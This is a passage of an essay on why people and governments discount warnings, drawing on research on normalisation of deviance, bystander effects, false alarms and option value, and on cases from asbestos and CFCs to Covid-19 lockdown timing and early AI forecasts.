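In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the idea that the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She found in years of flight reviews that both engineers and managers had come to accept damage to the seals, because every shuttle with damaged seals had landed safely. She called this the normalisation of deviance. NASA also expected engineers to support every claim with numbers, which normally made flights safer. That evening the rule weakened the engineers' warning, because they had a sound physical argument but few data. Those data looked inconsistent,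 since the seals had suffered damage on one of the warmest flights as well as on the coldest.

Better evidence was available. The people on the call compared only the flights with damaged seals. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. It was reasonable to ask the engineers for evidence, and a chart of all the flights would have provided much of it.

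Vaughan's account covers one component of one programme, and researchers studied that component because it failed. We can't tell from the account how often organisations accept a deviation and come to no harm.

In *Recasting the Warning–Response Problem* (2010), Christoph Meyer and colleagues questioned the common view that governments receive clear warnings about war and lack only the political will to act. They treated a warning as an attempt to persuade a particular person, whose response depends on how much he trusts the source and whether the message gives him something he can do. A warning that looks unmistakable in an archive may have reached a minister as one hedged paragraph among many. This approach can be used to examine individual cases, but it does not show how often good warnings fail.

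### A room filling with smoke

An experiment soon supported Schelling's point about dangers that everyone leaves to somebody else. In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, the experimenters let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room, according to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico.

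*Bystander Apathy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the results. 75% of the people who were alone left to report the smoke. When three strangers sat together, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. When a participant sat with two of the experimenters' confederates, who ignored the smoke, he reported it only 10% of the time.

If each stranger had been as likely to report as a person alone, the chance of nobody in a group reporting would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2%, so about 98% of the groups should have reported, but only 38% did. The 38% and 10% figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts groups and the second counts individuals. If the strangers decided independently, a 38% rate for groups corresponds to about 15% for each person, which means that strangers discouraged one another almost as much as the confederates discouraged the participants.

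One common explanation for bystanders' inaction is diffusion of responsibility, described in FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook. People in a group do less because they assume that others will act. The other common explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees only calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong.

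The smoke experiment was small, with 24 people alone, eight groups of strangers and ten people with confederates. The podcast Skeptoid describes more encouraging evidence from real emergencies, a study of video recordings of public fights in several countries. Somebody intervened about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were present. One likely reason for the difference is that a fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam. The original finding probably applies best to ambiguous dangers, including those that most early warnings describe. One writer later drew on it to claim that AI will have no fire alarm.

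### Growth curves, advice and experience

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria studied people's difficulty with the arithmetic of rapid growth in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed participants the first few values of a rapidly growing quantity, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to estimate a later one. One series ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value five steps after 148 is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. Neither explaining exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience of growing quantities improved the estimates.

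In their experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria assumed that growth would continue at the same rate, but real growth usually slows. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a company runs out of new customers. Someone who rejects a steep forecast because he expects growth to slow may well be right. The error found in the experiment was to accept the growth rate and then badly underestimate the result.

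In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked participants to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them another person's estimates and then asked for final answers. Participants usually moved less than halfway towards the advice, although averaging the two estimates would generally have been more accurate. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. Participants gave more weight to better advisers, but an adviser's reputation was easier to lose than to gain.

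If this explanation is right, people are likely to discount a warning especially heavily when it comes from an insider whose evidence is a trade secret. But the experiment used a low-stakes task, guessing dates, and the advisers knew about as much as the people they advised. Someone advised by an expert ought to move much more than halfway toward the expert's estimate, and the experiment did not measure how far he would.

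*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read about a risk with people who learned about it by trial. The study gave 100 students choices such as a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain loss. Half of the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to see the outcomes, and then chose one for a real payoff. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds and 28% of those who pressed the buttons. Over six such choices, the average difference between the groups was 36 percentage points.

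The students who pressed buttons stopped early, after a median of 15 presses, and most had seen the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In the choice above, all twelve students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only six of the other thirteen did. Recent results also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

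This leaves open whether the students misjudged their evidence or had too little of it. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples explained the difference. Barron and Ursino argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that people give rare events too little weight even apart from the effect of small samples. Later studies point to a smaller effect. Hertwig and Wulff report in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (2021) an average difference of 18.7 percentage points in choices between a safe and a risky option, and 7 points when both options are risky.

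Hertwig and Wulff explain how experience without harm could weaken real warnings. For a vaccine that causes a seizure in 2 of every 10,000 children, a doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing a single case, so most doctors have seen only safe injections. A warning has more effect if it comes before people build up such experience than after.

Nearly 800,000 people live in the area of greatest danger around Mount Vesuvius. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most of them have never seen it erupt. Suppose the chance of an eruption were 1% a year, a figure invented for illustration. A resident would have an 82% chance of seeing no eruption in twenty years, so twenty quiet years would be very little evidence that volcanologists are wrong about the danger.

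Research on this gap shows that people who only read about a rare danger tend to give it too much weight, so a public with no experience of a technology might overreact to a vivid description of what could go wrong rather than discount it. Hertwig and Wulff add that the research offers no insight into cases where people have neither experience of a risk nor a valid estimate of its probability. This is true of many early warnings about new technology.

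### Floods, insurance and votes

If safe experience makes people relax, a disaster should alarm them. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tested this with records of floods and flood-insurance policies across the United States. The number of policies rose sharply in the year after a flood and then fell steadily back to its earlier level. Seeing a flood on the news also had an effect. In communities that had not flooded but received the same television stations as those that had, the number of policies rose by a third as much.

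It can be rational for flood insurance purchases to rise after a flood and then fall. Suppose a town had three floods in thirty years, which suggests a risk of 10% a year. Another flood the next year would raise the estimate to about 13%, and nine dry years would bring it back to 10%. Gallagher found that the purchases best fit a model in which people update their beliefs sensibly but forget past floods or never knew about them. A newcomer, for instance, may not know about a flood twenty years ago. In a summary of the study, Gallagher (2014) notes that homeowners made little use of older information even though official maps showed the risk in detail.

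Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of 1,300 settlements, which found that people moved back towards the river in the second generation after a major flood. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding have no flood insurance. A disaster can therefore make people willing to pay for protection for a time, but anyone who wants a lasting precaution has to secure it before that willingness fades.

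Elected officials have a further reason to wait. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending with election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point. Yet the paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

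The $15 is an average over past projects, and the next project might prevent less. The election results also leave the voters' motives uncertain. Voters may be uninformed rather than indifferent, because relief arrives as a cheque when people are paying attention, while few would notice a stronger culvert. Living through disasters does not seem to correct this, since people in the fire-prone areas of northern California and on hurricane coasts have been no more willing than other Americans to support spending on preparedness.

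Lyman Briggs's fear of Congress in 1940 fits this pattern, because he could expect blame for a visible waste of money but little credit for a precaution.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Wohlstetter and Betts both thought that false alarms weaken the response to later warnings. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the idea in the laboratory and described the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it and later threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time. But Breznitz measured fear, and people who feel less afraid may still take shelter.

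Designers usually set automatic alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity, so they miss almost nothing, but most of the alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites research in which operators came to trust such systems less, reacted more slowly and ignored more alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to respond to collision warnings, and others in which the rate of false alarms made little difference.

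Tornado warnings offer the best evidence from outside the laboratory, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that when an area's false-alarm rate rose by one standard deviation, expected deaths rose by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. False alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about the same size, and they concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. If so, the shift towards fewer false alarms after the Joplin tornado probably led to about as many deaths as it prevented.

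Simmons and Sutter had no record of what people did when they heard a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county and asked what they had done. Where the share of false alarms had been ten percentage points higher, the odds that people had taken protective action were roughly 18% lower.

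People did not seem to know how often their local warnings were false. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings were false. Their ratings did not predict what they did. A false-alarm rate seems unlikely to influence people who are unaware of it, though they may learn to ignore sirens without counting the false alarms. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in other ways. The sample covered only seventeen counties, so there were at most seventeen false-alarm rates to compare. The response rate was only 11%, partly because the researchers called each number no more than four times. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their results.

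Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and did not find the effect. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, people reported more relief than anger, and 58% said it would make them more likely to listen to the next warning.

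This survey could easily have missed a real effect. The average county in it had a false-alarm rate of almost 90%, and about three in ten participants lived where every recent warning had been false, which left few places with reliable warnings for comparison. Participants also had to remember what they had done and predict what they would do. People who take warnings seriously may also notice more of the false ones. Together, the tornado studies suggest that false alarms do some harm, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. Officials who withhold a warning for fear of losing credibility may be overestimating that risk.

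### Reasonable doubt and error

Discounting a warning is reasonable if an impartial person with the same information would discount it as much. By that test, most of these habits are reasonable in some circumstances and mistaken in others.

| What the listener does | Reasonable when | An error when |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one signal little weight | It would be about as likely without the danger | Data that would show its meaning are at hand and nobody checks them |
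| Demands proof of danger | Such proof could exist in time | Only the accident could supply it |
| Takes comfort from other people's calm | They know more than he does | They are taking comfort from his |
| Prefers his own opinion to advice | He knows more than the adviser | The adviser knows more but cannot reveal her reasons |
| Relies on safe experience | It is long compared with how rare the harm is | It is short, or conditions have changed |
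| Doubts a steep forecast | Something is likely to slow the growth | He accepts the growth rate but underestimates the result |
| Doubts a source with many false alarms | He lowers his estimate of the danger to match its record | He ignores a warning that still justifies a cheap precaution |

The last row matters most for policy, because a listener can correctly judge how likely a warning is to be true and still make the wrong decision. Someone who knows that three-quarters of tornado warnings are false is right to doubt the next one, but he should still go down to the basement, because it takes only a few minutes.

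The table leaves out political incentives because they can delay action even when officials judge the danger correctly. An official may believe a warning and still expect to win more votes by providing relief after a disaster than by working to prevent it. Waiting is then reasonable for the official even though it is bad for the public, and stronger evidence of the danger would do little to change that choice.

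## What waiting has cost, and when it pays, 1974 to 2025

Waiting for proof can benefit the public as well as officials. Evidence often improves with time, and a government that waits may learn it never needed to spend anything. Whether waiting turns out better than acting early depends mainly on how much of the harm the government can still prevent once it has proof.

### The value of keeping a choice open

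Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined the choice between developing a natural area and leaving it alone. People who leave a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but they cannot restore it once they have flooded it. If they expect to learn more about the valley's worth, leaving it alone has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD calls this extra value quasi-option value (more plainly, option value) and defines it as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

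Arrow and Fisher argued for delaying land development as a precaution. Opponents of regulation use the same reasoning to argue for delaying a rule. Both uses can be legitimate because, as the OECD points out, the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. Option value is a reason to postpone whichever step is harder to undo.

Suppose that a precaution costs 10 and that a danger has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 100. Acting now prevents the whole loss, so it costs 10 whether or not the danger is real. Never acting costs 20 on average. The action threshold is 10%, so a 20% probability seems to justify acting.

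Now suppose that the government can wait and will then learn for certain whether the danger is real. If it isn't, the government spends nothing. If it is, the government pays 10 for the precaution and also suffers the part of the loss that it can no longer prevent. With *s* as the share that it can still prevent, the average cost of waiting is

0.2 × (10 + 100 × (1 − *s*)) = 22 − 20*s*

This is less than 10 only if *s* is above 0.6. Waiting therefore leads to a smaller average loss only if the government can still prevent more than 60% of the harm after the proof arrives. The average loss from waiting is 2 if the government can prevent all of the harm, and 14 if it can prevent only 40%.

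The calculation so far assumes that a mistaken precaution wastes only the 10 spent on it. Some mistaken rules also do lasting damage, for instance by driving an industry abroad, or stay in force for years because nobody repeals them. This extra cost arises only if the danger is not real, which has a probability of 0.8. Other rules are easy to drop, and the government then recovers part of its spending.

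| If the danger proves unreal, the rule | Average cost of acting now | Waiting is cheaper if the share still preventable is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ends early and saves 5 | 6 | 80% |
| Costs nothing extra | 10 | 60% |
| Costs 5 extra | 14 | 40% |
| Costs 10 extra | 18 | 20% |

If the extra cost is more than 12.5, acting now is worse than never acting. But a credible promise to review a rule after a few years strengthens the case for adopting it now.

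*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. This is often untrue of a new technology. Suppose the government could still prevent 80% of the harm after proof arrives, so that waiting costs only 6. If there is an even chance that no proof will come until the full loss has happened, the average cost of waiting rises to 13, and acting now is cheaper. Waiting is hardest to defend when nobody uses the time to learn anything, as in the months of 1939 when no American was measuring how many neutrons graphite absorbs. But sometimes people can learn about a technology only by using it, and then a ban delays the learning too.

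### Collingridge's dilemma

As a technology spreads, the share of its harm that a government can still prevent usually falls. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting could solve this, and advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people could detect quickly and correct cheaply.

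Leaded petrol shows how much harm can come from acting late. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), its second collection of case histories, recounts that many experts warned of the likely health effects at a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925. An equally effective alcohol additive was available, but the industry chose lead. For decades almost all the research came from industry. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people's bodies contained hundreds of times as much lead as before the industrial revolution. Nearly every country had stopped using leaded petrol by 2012, but much of the lead is still in the soil.

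But ignorance was only part of the problem. Experts had identified the danger when a change would have been cheap. Decision-makers wanted more proof than those experts could give, then left the search for it to the companies selling the product.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle challenges the seeing-is-believing standard. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is modest, since it does not specify how much evidence is enough and applies only to cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require anyone who introduces a technology to show first that it is safe.

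Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle would forbid every available choice. Approving a drug may injure some patients, but refusing it may leave others to die of the disease, so someone who must avoid all serious risks can do neither. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only one of the risks, often the newer or more vivid one. Adam Oliver of the London School of Economics similarly explains the principle's appeal by arguing that people who dislike uncertainty give too much weight to a slight chance of the worst outcome. Sunstein still supports precautions against catastrophe if regulators also count the risks those precautions create.

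Critics often cite nuclear power. One of them, John Graham, argued that the United States in effect stopped ordering reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and became deeply dependent on fossil fuels as a result. Hansen and Tickner reply in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 collection, that the decline began well before the accident. By late 1975, power companies had deferred 122 of 191 reactor projects, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. This weakens Graham's account of the cause, but not his broader point that a government rejecting reactors as too dangerous also has to count the deaths from the smoke of coal-fired power stations.

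Regulators often have options between a ban and doing nothing. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which manufacturers add to bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so a ban could have killed people. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture lowered the amount of nitrite and required manufacturers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that the nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to about a fifth of its former level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

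### Asbestos and the ozone layer

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that breathing asbestos dust had injured workers. The European Environment Agency notes that the British government decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, in 1998, and that the EU followed in 1999.

The hundred years overstate how long governments ignored the case for a ban. Deane's evidence supported controlling the dust, which British regulations first required in 1931. The case for a ban became much stronger in 1960, when researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that can follow even fairly light exposure. Counted from 1960, the British delay was 38 years. According to a Dutch estimate in the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Precautionary Principle*, the Netherlands would have avoided some 34,000 victims and 41 billion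 guilders in costs if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

Mesothelioma usually develops decades after exposure, so visible proof is a very poor signal for action. If people fall ill thirty years after breathing the dust, a government that waits for the first deaths has already allowed thirty years of exposure, and a ban cannot undo that exposure. Incentives also favour delay. The European Environment Agency's first *Late lessons from early warnings* collection (2001) observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign, while the costs of inaction are vaguer, more widely spread and felt later.

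Governments moved faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

| Date | Policy | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
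| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans | Chemistry and models, but no observed loss |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, which promises cooperation but no cuts | Still no published observation of a large loss |
| September 1987 | Governments agree in Montreal to halve CFC use by the end of the century | A large seasonal loss over Antarctica, with its cause still in dispute |
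| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to end CFC use by 2000 | Measurements from aircraft and a major scientific review that blame CFCs |

The American ban came before anyone had seen the damage. Governments signed the Montreal agreement two years after British researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole, but before scientists had settled its cause. They acted without conclusive proof but with a visible sign of harm, and nobody knows whether they would have agreed to the cuts if the hole had not appeared.

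There were two reasons to act early on CFCs. Manufacturers could cheaply replace them in spray cans, and the gases already released would stay in the air long after all emissions stopped. One of the most common CFCs has an atmospheric lifetime of about a century, so roughly four-fifths of it would remain twenty years later. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. The estimate is based on a comparison with a modelled world in which CFC use continued.

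### Calls for more research

In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies published an advertisement promising to support research into smoking and health. For decades afterwards they argued that whether smoking caused the disease was still an open question. One of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 internal document that "Doubt is our product", five years after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

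*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies this precedent to debates about AI. It quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and pairs this with a 1990 paper in which the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Oil companies made similar arguments in public, yet Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the warming forecasts Exxon's own scientists made between 1977 and 2003 were accurate.

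Singer's sentence was defensible in 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that natural variation might account for much of the warming seen so far, and that unequivocal detection of the human effect was probably at least a decade away. An honest sceptic and a company protecting its sales can ask for more research in the same words. A cigarette company would make the request whether or not cigarettes were dangerous, so its request is almost no evidence either way.

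Waiting for research is justified only if the research can change the decision and finish in time, and if the people deciding see the results. A company that asks for more evidence while hiding its own findings takes away the benefit of waiting. In Minamata, Japan, the chemical company Chisso discharged methylmercury into a bay where people fished. According to the European Environment Agency, Chisso knew about the discharge and obstructed research into the illness it caused. Doctors officially identified the disease in 1956, but the government did not accept the cause until 1968, the year Chisso stopped using the process that produced the methylmercury.

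### The millennium bug and swine flu

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have treated the date as 1900. Governments and companies spent years and an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide correcting this fault, known as Y2K. Very little went wrong. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and about 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

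Y2K is the standard example of the prevention paradox, in which a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. A quiet January 2000 was likely if the repairs had worked, and equally likely if the danger had always been trivial. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, so those who had thought the spending wasteful and those who had thought it essential could both keep their opinion.

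The places that did little provide better evidence. Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but also had few serious failures. If the fault had been as dangerous as many feared, these countries should have suffered more. Defenders of the spending answer that some of these countries depended less on old software and that all benefited from products that suppliers had already corrected. Engineers had also found many real faults in testing.

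The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the work was worth doing in advance. A bank could not safely wait for its payment system to fail, but a firm could wait to repair a program that might print the wrong year on an invoice, because it could still prevent nearly all the harm after seeing the mistake.

The American swine flu warning of 1976 was more clearly a false alarm. That January, a new flu strain related to the deadly 1918 virus made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. Only 40 million of about 200 million Americans got the vaccine, too few for vaccination to explain why the epidemic never came.

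Officials had good reasons for concern. According to Hansen and Tickner, every previous new flu strain had caused a major epidemic. The vaccine programme had a budget of $135 million, while the 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 people. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar financial loss, the programme was worth its budget at any probability of an epidemic above about 7%, even without counting the lives saved. A reasonable official could have put the probability higher than that. But this calculation leaves out the harm from the campaign itself, which led to some deaths and took resources from other health problems.

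One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have kept the choice open, but the head of the Center for Disease Control and several colleagues thought distribution would take too long, as it had in the 1957 pandemic, when health workers gave only about a quarter of the doses before the large outbreaks began. The minutes of the advisers' meeting contain no real discussion of the proposal. Stoto (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle and Emerging Biological Risks*, sees a broader tendency for health officials to take full action or none, when they could choose an intermediate measure and adjust it as information arrives.

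### A week's delay in March 2020

In the early weeks of Covid-19, a short delay could matter as much as years of delay with asbestos. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments imposed strong measures. At that rate, infections multiply by 2^(7/3), or about five, in a week. People tend to underestimate such growth even when they know the rate. National estimates of the doubling time ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days, so the weekly multiple could be anywhere from three to nine. Most early published estimates were five to seven days, so an official relying on them would have expected a week's delay to multiply infections only two or three times.

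Waiting for visible results made matters worse. Pellis and colleagues found that a measure typically took at least nine days to show up in the figures, because people take time to fall ill, reach hospital and get a test result. Cases were doubling every three days, so they could rise eightfold before a government knew whether its last measure had worked.

The British government advised people to limit their contacts on 16 March 2020 and announced a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. The Inquiry estimated that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England alone by 1 July 2020. It also found that if the advisory restrictions had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

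The figure comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted a model of infection to English data on deaths, hospital patients and tests, then ran it again with different lockdown dates. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400), while locking down a week later raised them to 132,800. The delay added far more deaths than the earlier lockdown prevented because the epidemic was larger by then. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward.

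In the model, an earlier lockdown halved deaths, a much smaller effect than the fivefold difference in infections that three-day doubling would suggest. The fivefold figure would hold only if growth were unchecked and every later infection fell in proportion. But people had started to change their behaviour before the lockdown, and the virus kept spreading in care homes after it. A separate simulation, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June.

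Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, had already rejected Knock and colleagues' death estimates. In the original model, the trend in transmission could change only at chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements or measures, so any change tended to look like an effect of those measures. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model with a more flexible curve and corrected some assumptions about how quickly the illness develops. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown. They concluded that there was no sound basis for using the model to estimate deaths under other lockdown dates, though they did not claim that lockdowns had no effect.

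The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees British official statistics, raised two further problems in February 2026. The Inquiry's executive summary had overstated the certainty of the reduction in deaths by saying that modelling had "established" it. The regulator also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the scenario had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The Inquiry's secretary replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording had been too definite. He stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, which he said rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard.

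The 23,000 figure is therefore an estimate of the deaths caused by delaying the whole set of measures, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the legal order to stay at home. The case for acting early is stronger than the case for any particular number or measure. Someone who agrees with Wood and Wit that voluntary measures had already reversed the epidemic's growth could still think that starting those measures sooner would have saved many lives.

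Early action could also do serious harm. India locked down on 24 March 2020 with 434 confirmed cases and no deaths, according to Pellis and colleagues, who thought starting so early might have improved the country's chances of containing the virus. Wood and Wit cite a UNICEF estimate that disruption from containment measures in India, especially during that lockdown, caused about 150,000 extra child deaths and 60,000 extra stillbirths. They compare this with an Indian estimate that the lockdown prevented 80,000 deaths from Covid-19. These estimates are uncertain too, and they do not cover exactly the same measures, but a government that acts before harm is visible still has to consider how its precautions will affect people.

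### How fair the "Late lessons" sample was

The European Environment Agency's first collection contained 14 case studies, all of them misses. The editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but found none they considered suitable. Y2K was among the possibilities for later study, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency's twelve lessons from the cases include looking for blind spots in scientific knowledge and avoiding "paralysis by analysis" when there are reasonable grounds for concern.

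For the second collection, Hansen and Tickner found 88 cases that had been called false alarms. They agreed with that description in only four: the swine flu campaign, American warning labels on saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, which it did not. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. They concluded that false alarms are rare compared with misses and that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

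Their review shows that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm without good evidence, but it doesn't measure how common false alarms are. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles, many by critics of regulation. The agency's editors and advisers supplied the misses, and they were looking for ignored warnings. Neither list is a sample of all warnings, so comparing their lengths doesn't give an error rate.

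The definition also made false alarms hard to find. A case counted only if a government had imposed a measure and scientists later had high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. This excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government had restricted the vaccine. The exclusion makes sense in a study of regulation, but a count of how often warnings are wrong should include the claim as a harmful false alarm, since vaccination rates in Britain fell. A rule that was far too strict for a small but real risk did not count either. Hansen and Tickner classified acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive high-altitude forests, although the US government's research programme had found no known harm to most forests.

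Unsettled cases can change category as evidence accumulates. Hansen and Tickner classed mobile phones and brain cancer as unsettled in 2013, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link. Other cases may never be settled. If a government bans a harmless product, nobody accumulates the years of safe use that would show the ban to be unnecessary. This is the prevention paradox in reverse, and it makes false alarms look rarer than they are.

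A fairer study would list every warning that scientists or officials recorded in a given year, before anyone knew the outcomes, and follow all of them for several decades. It would also apply the same standard of proof to misses and false alarms. Neither "Late lessons" collection attempted this, so their case histories are much better evidence of the harm that ignoring a sound warning can cause than of how often warnings are sound.

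## How predictions about AI have turned out, 1957 to 2026

Nobody has done such a study for AI. But many forecasts gave dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Some forecasters were building the technology, and others were outsiders predicting it for prize money. A forecast can be right about what a machine will be able to do but wrong about when, or right about both but wrong about how people will use the machine.

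### Simon and Minsky

In November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave a lecture, written with the computer scientist Allen Newell, in which he predicted, among other things, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Simon and Newell were insiders whose own program had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on logic.

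A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Both capabilities took about forty years to achieve instead of the predicted ten.

Simon went further in 1965 and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said he was misquoted.

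First-hand knowledge misled these men because they knew mainly how their programs performed on small problems. The programs searched through combinations of possible steps, and as a problem gets larger, the number of combinations grows far faster than any computer's speed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had not delivered what its founders promised, and Britain cut most of its funding for the field.

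In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years from the time they were writing. Experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, so on that evidence a listener in 2012 had no reason to prefer an expert's date to a journalist's.

### Driverless cars and radiologists

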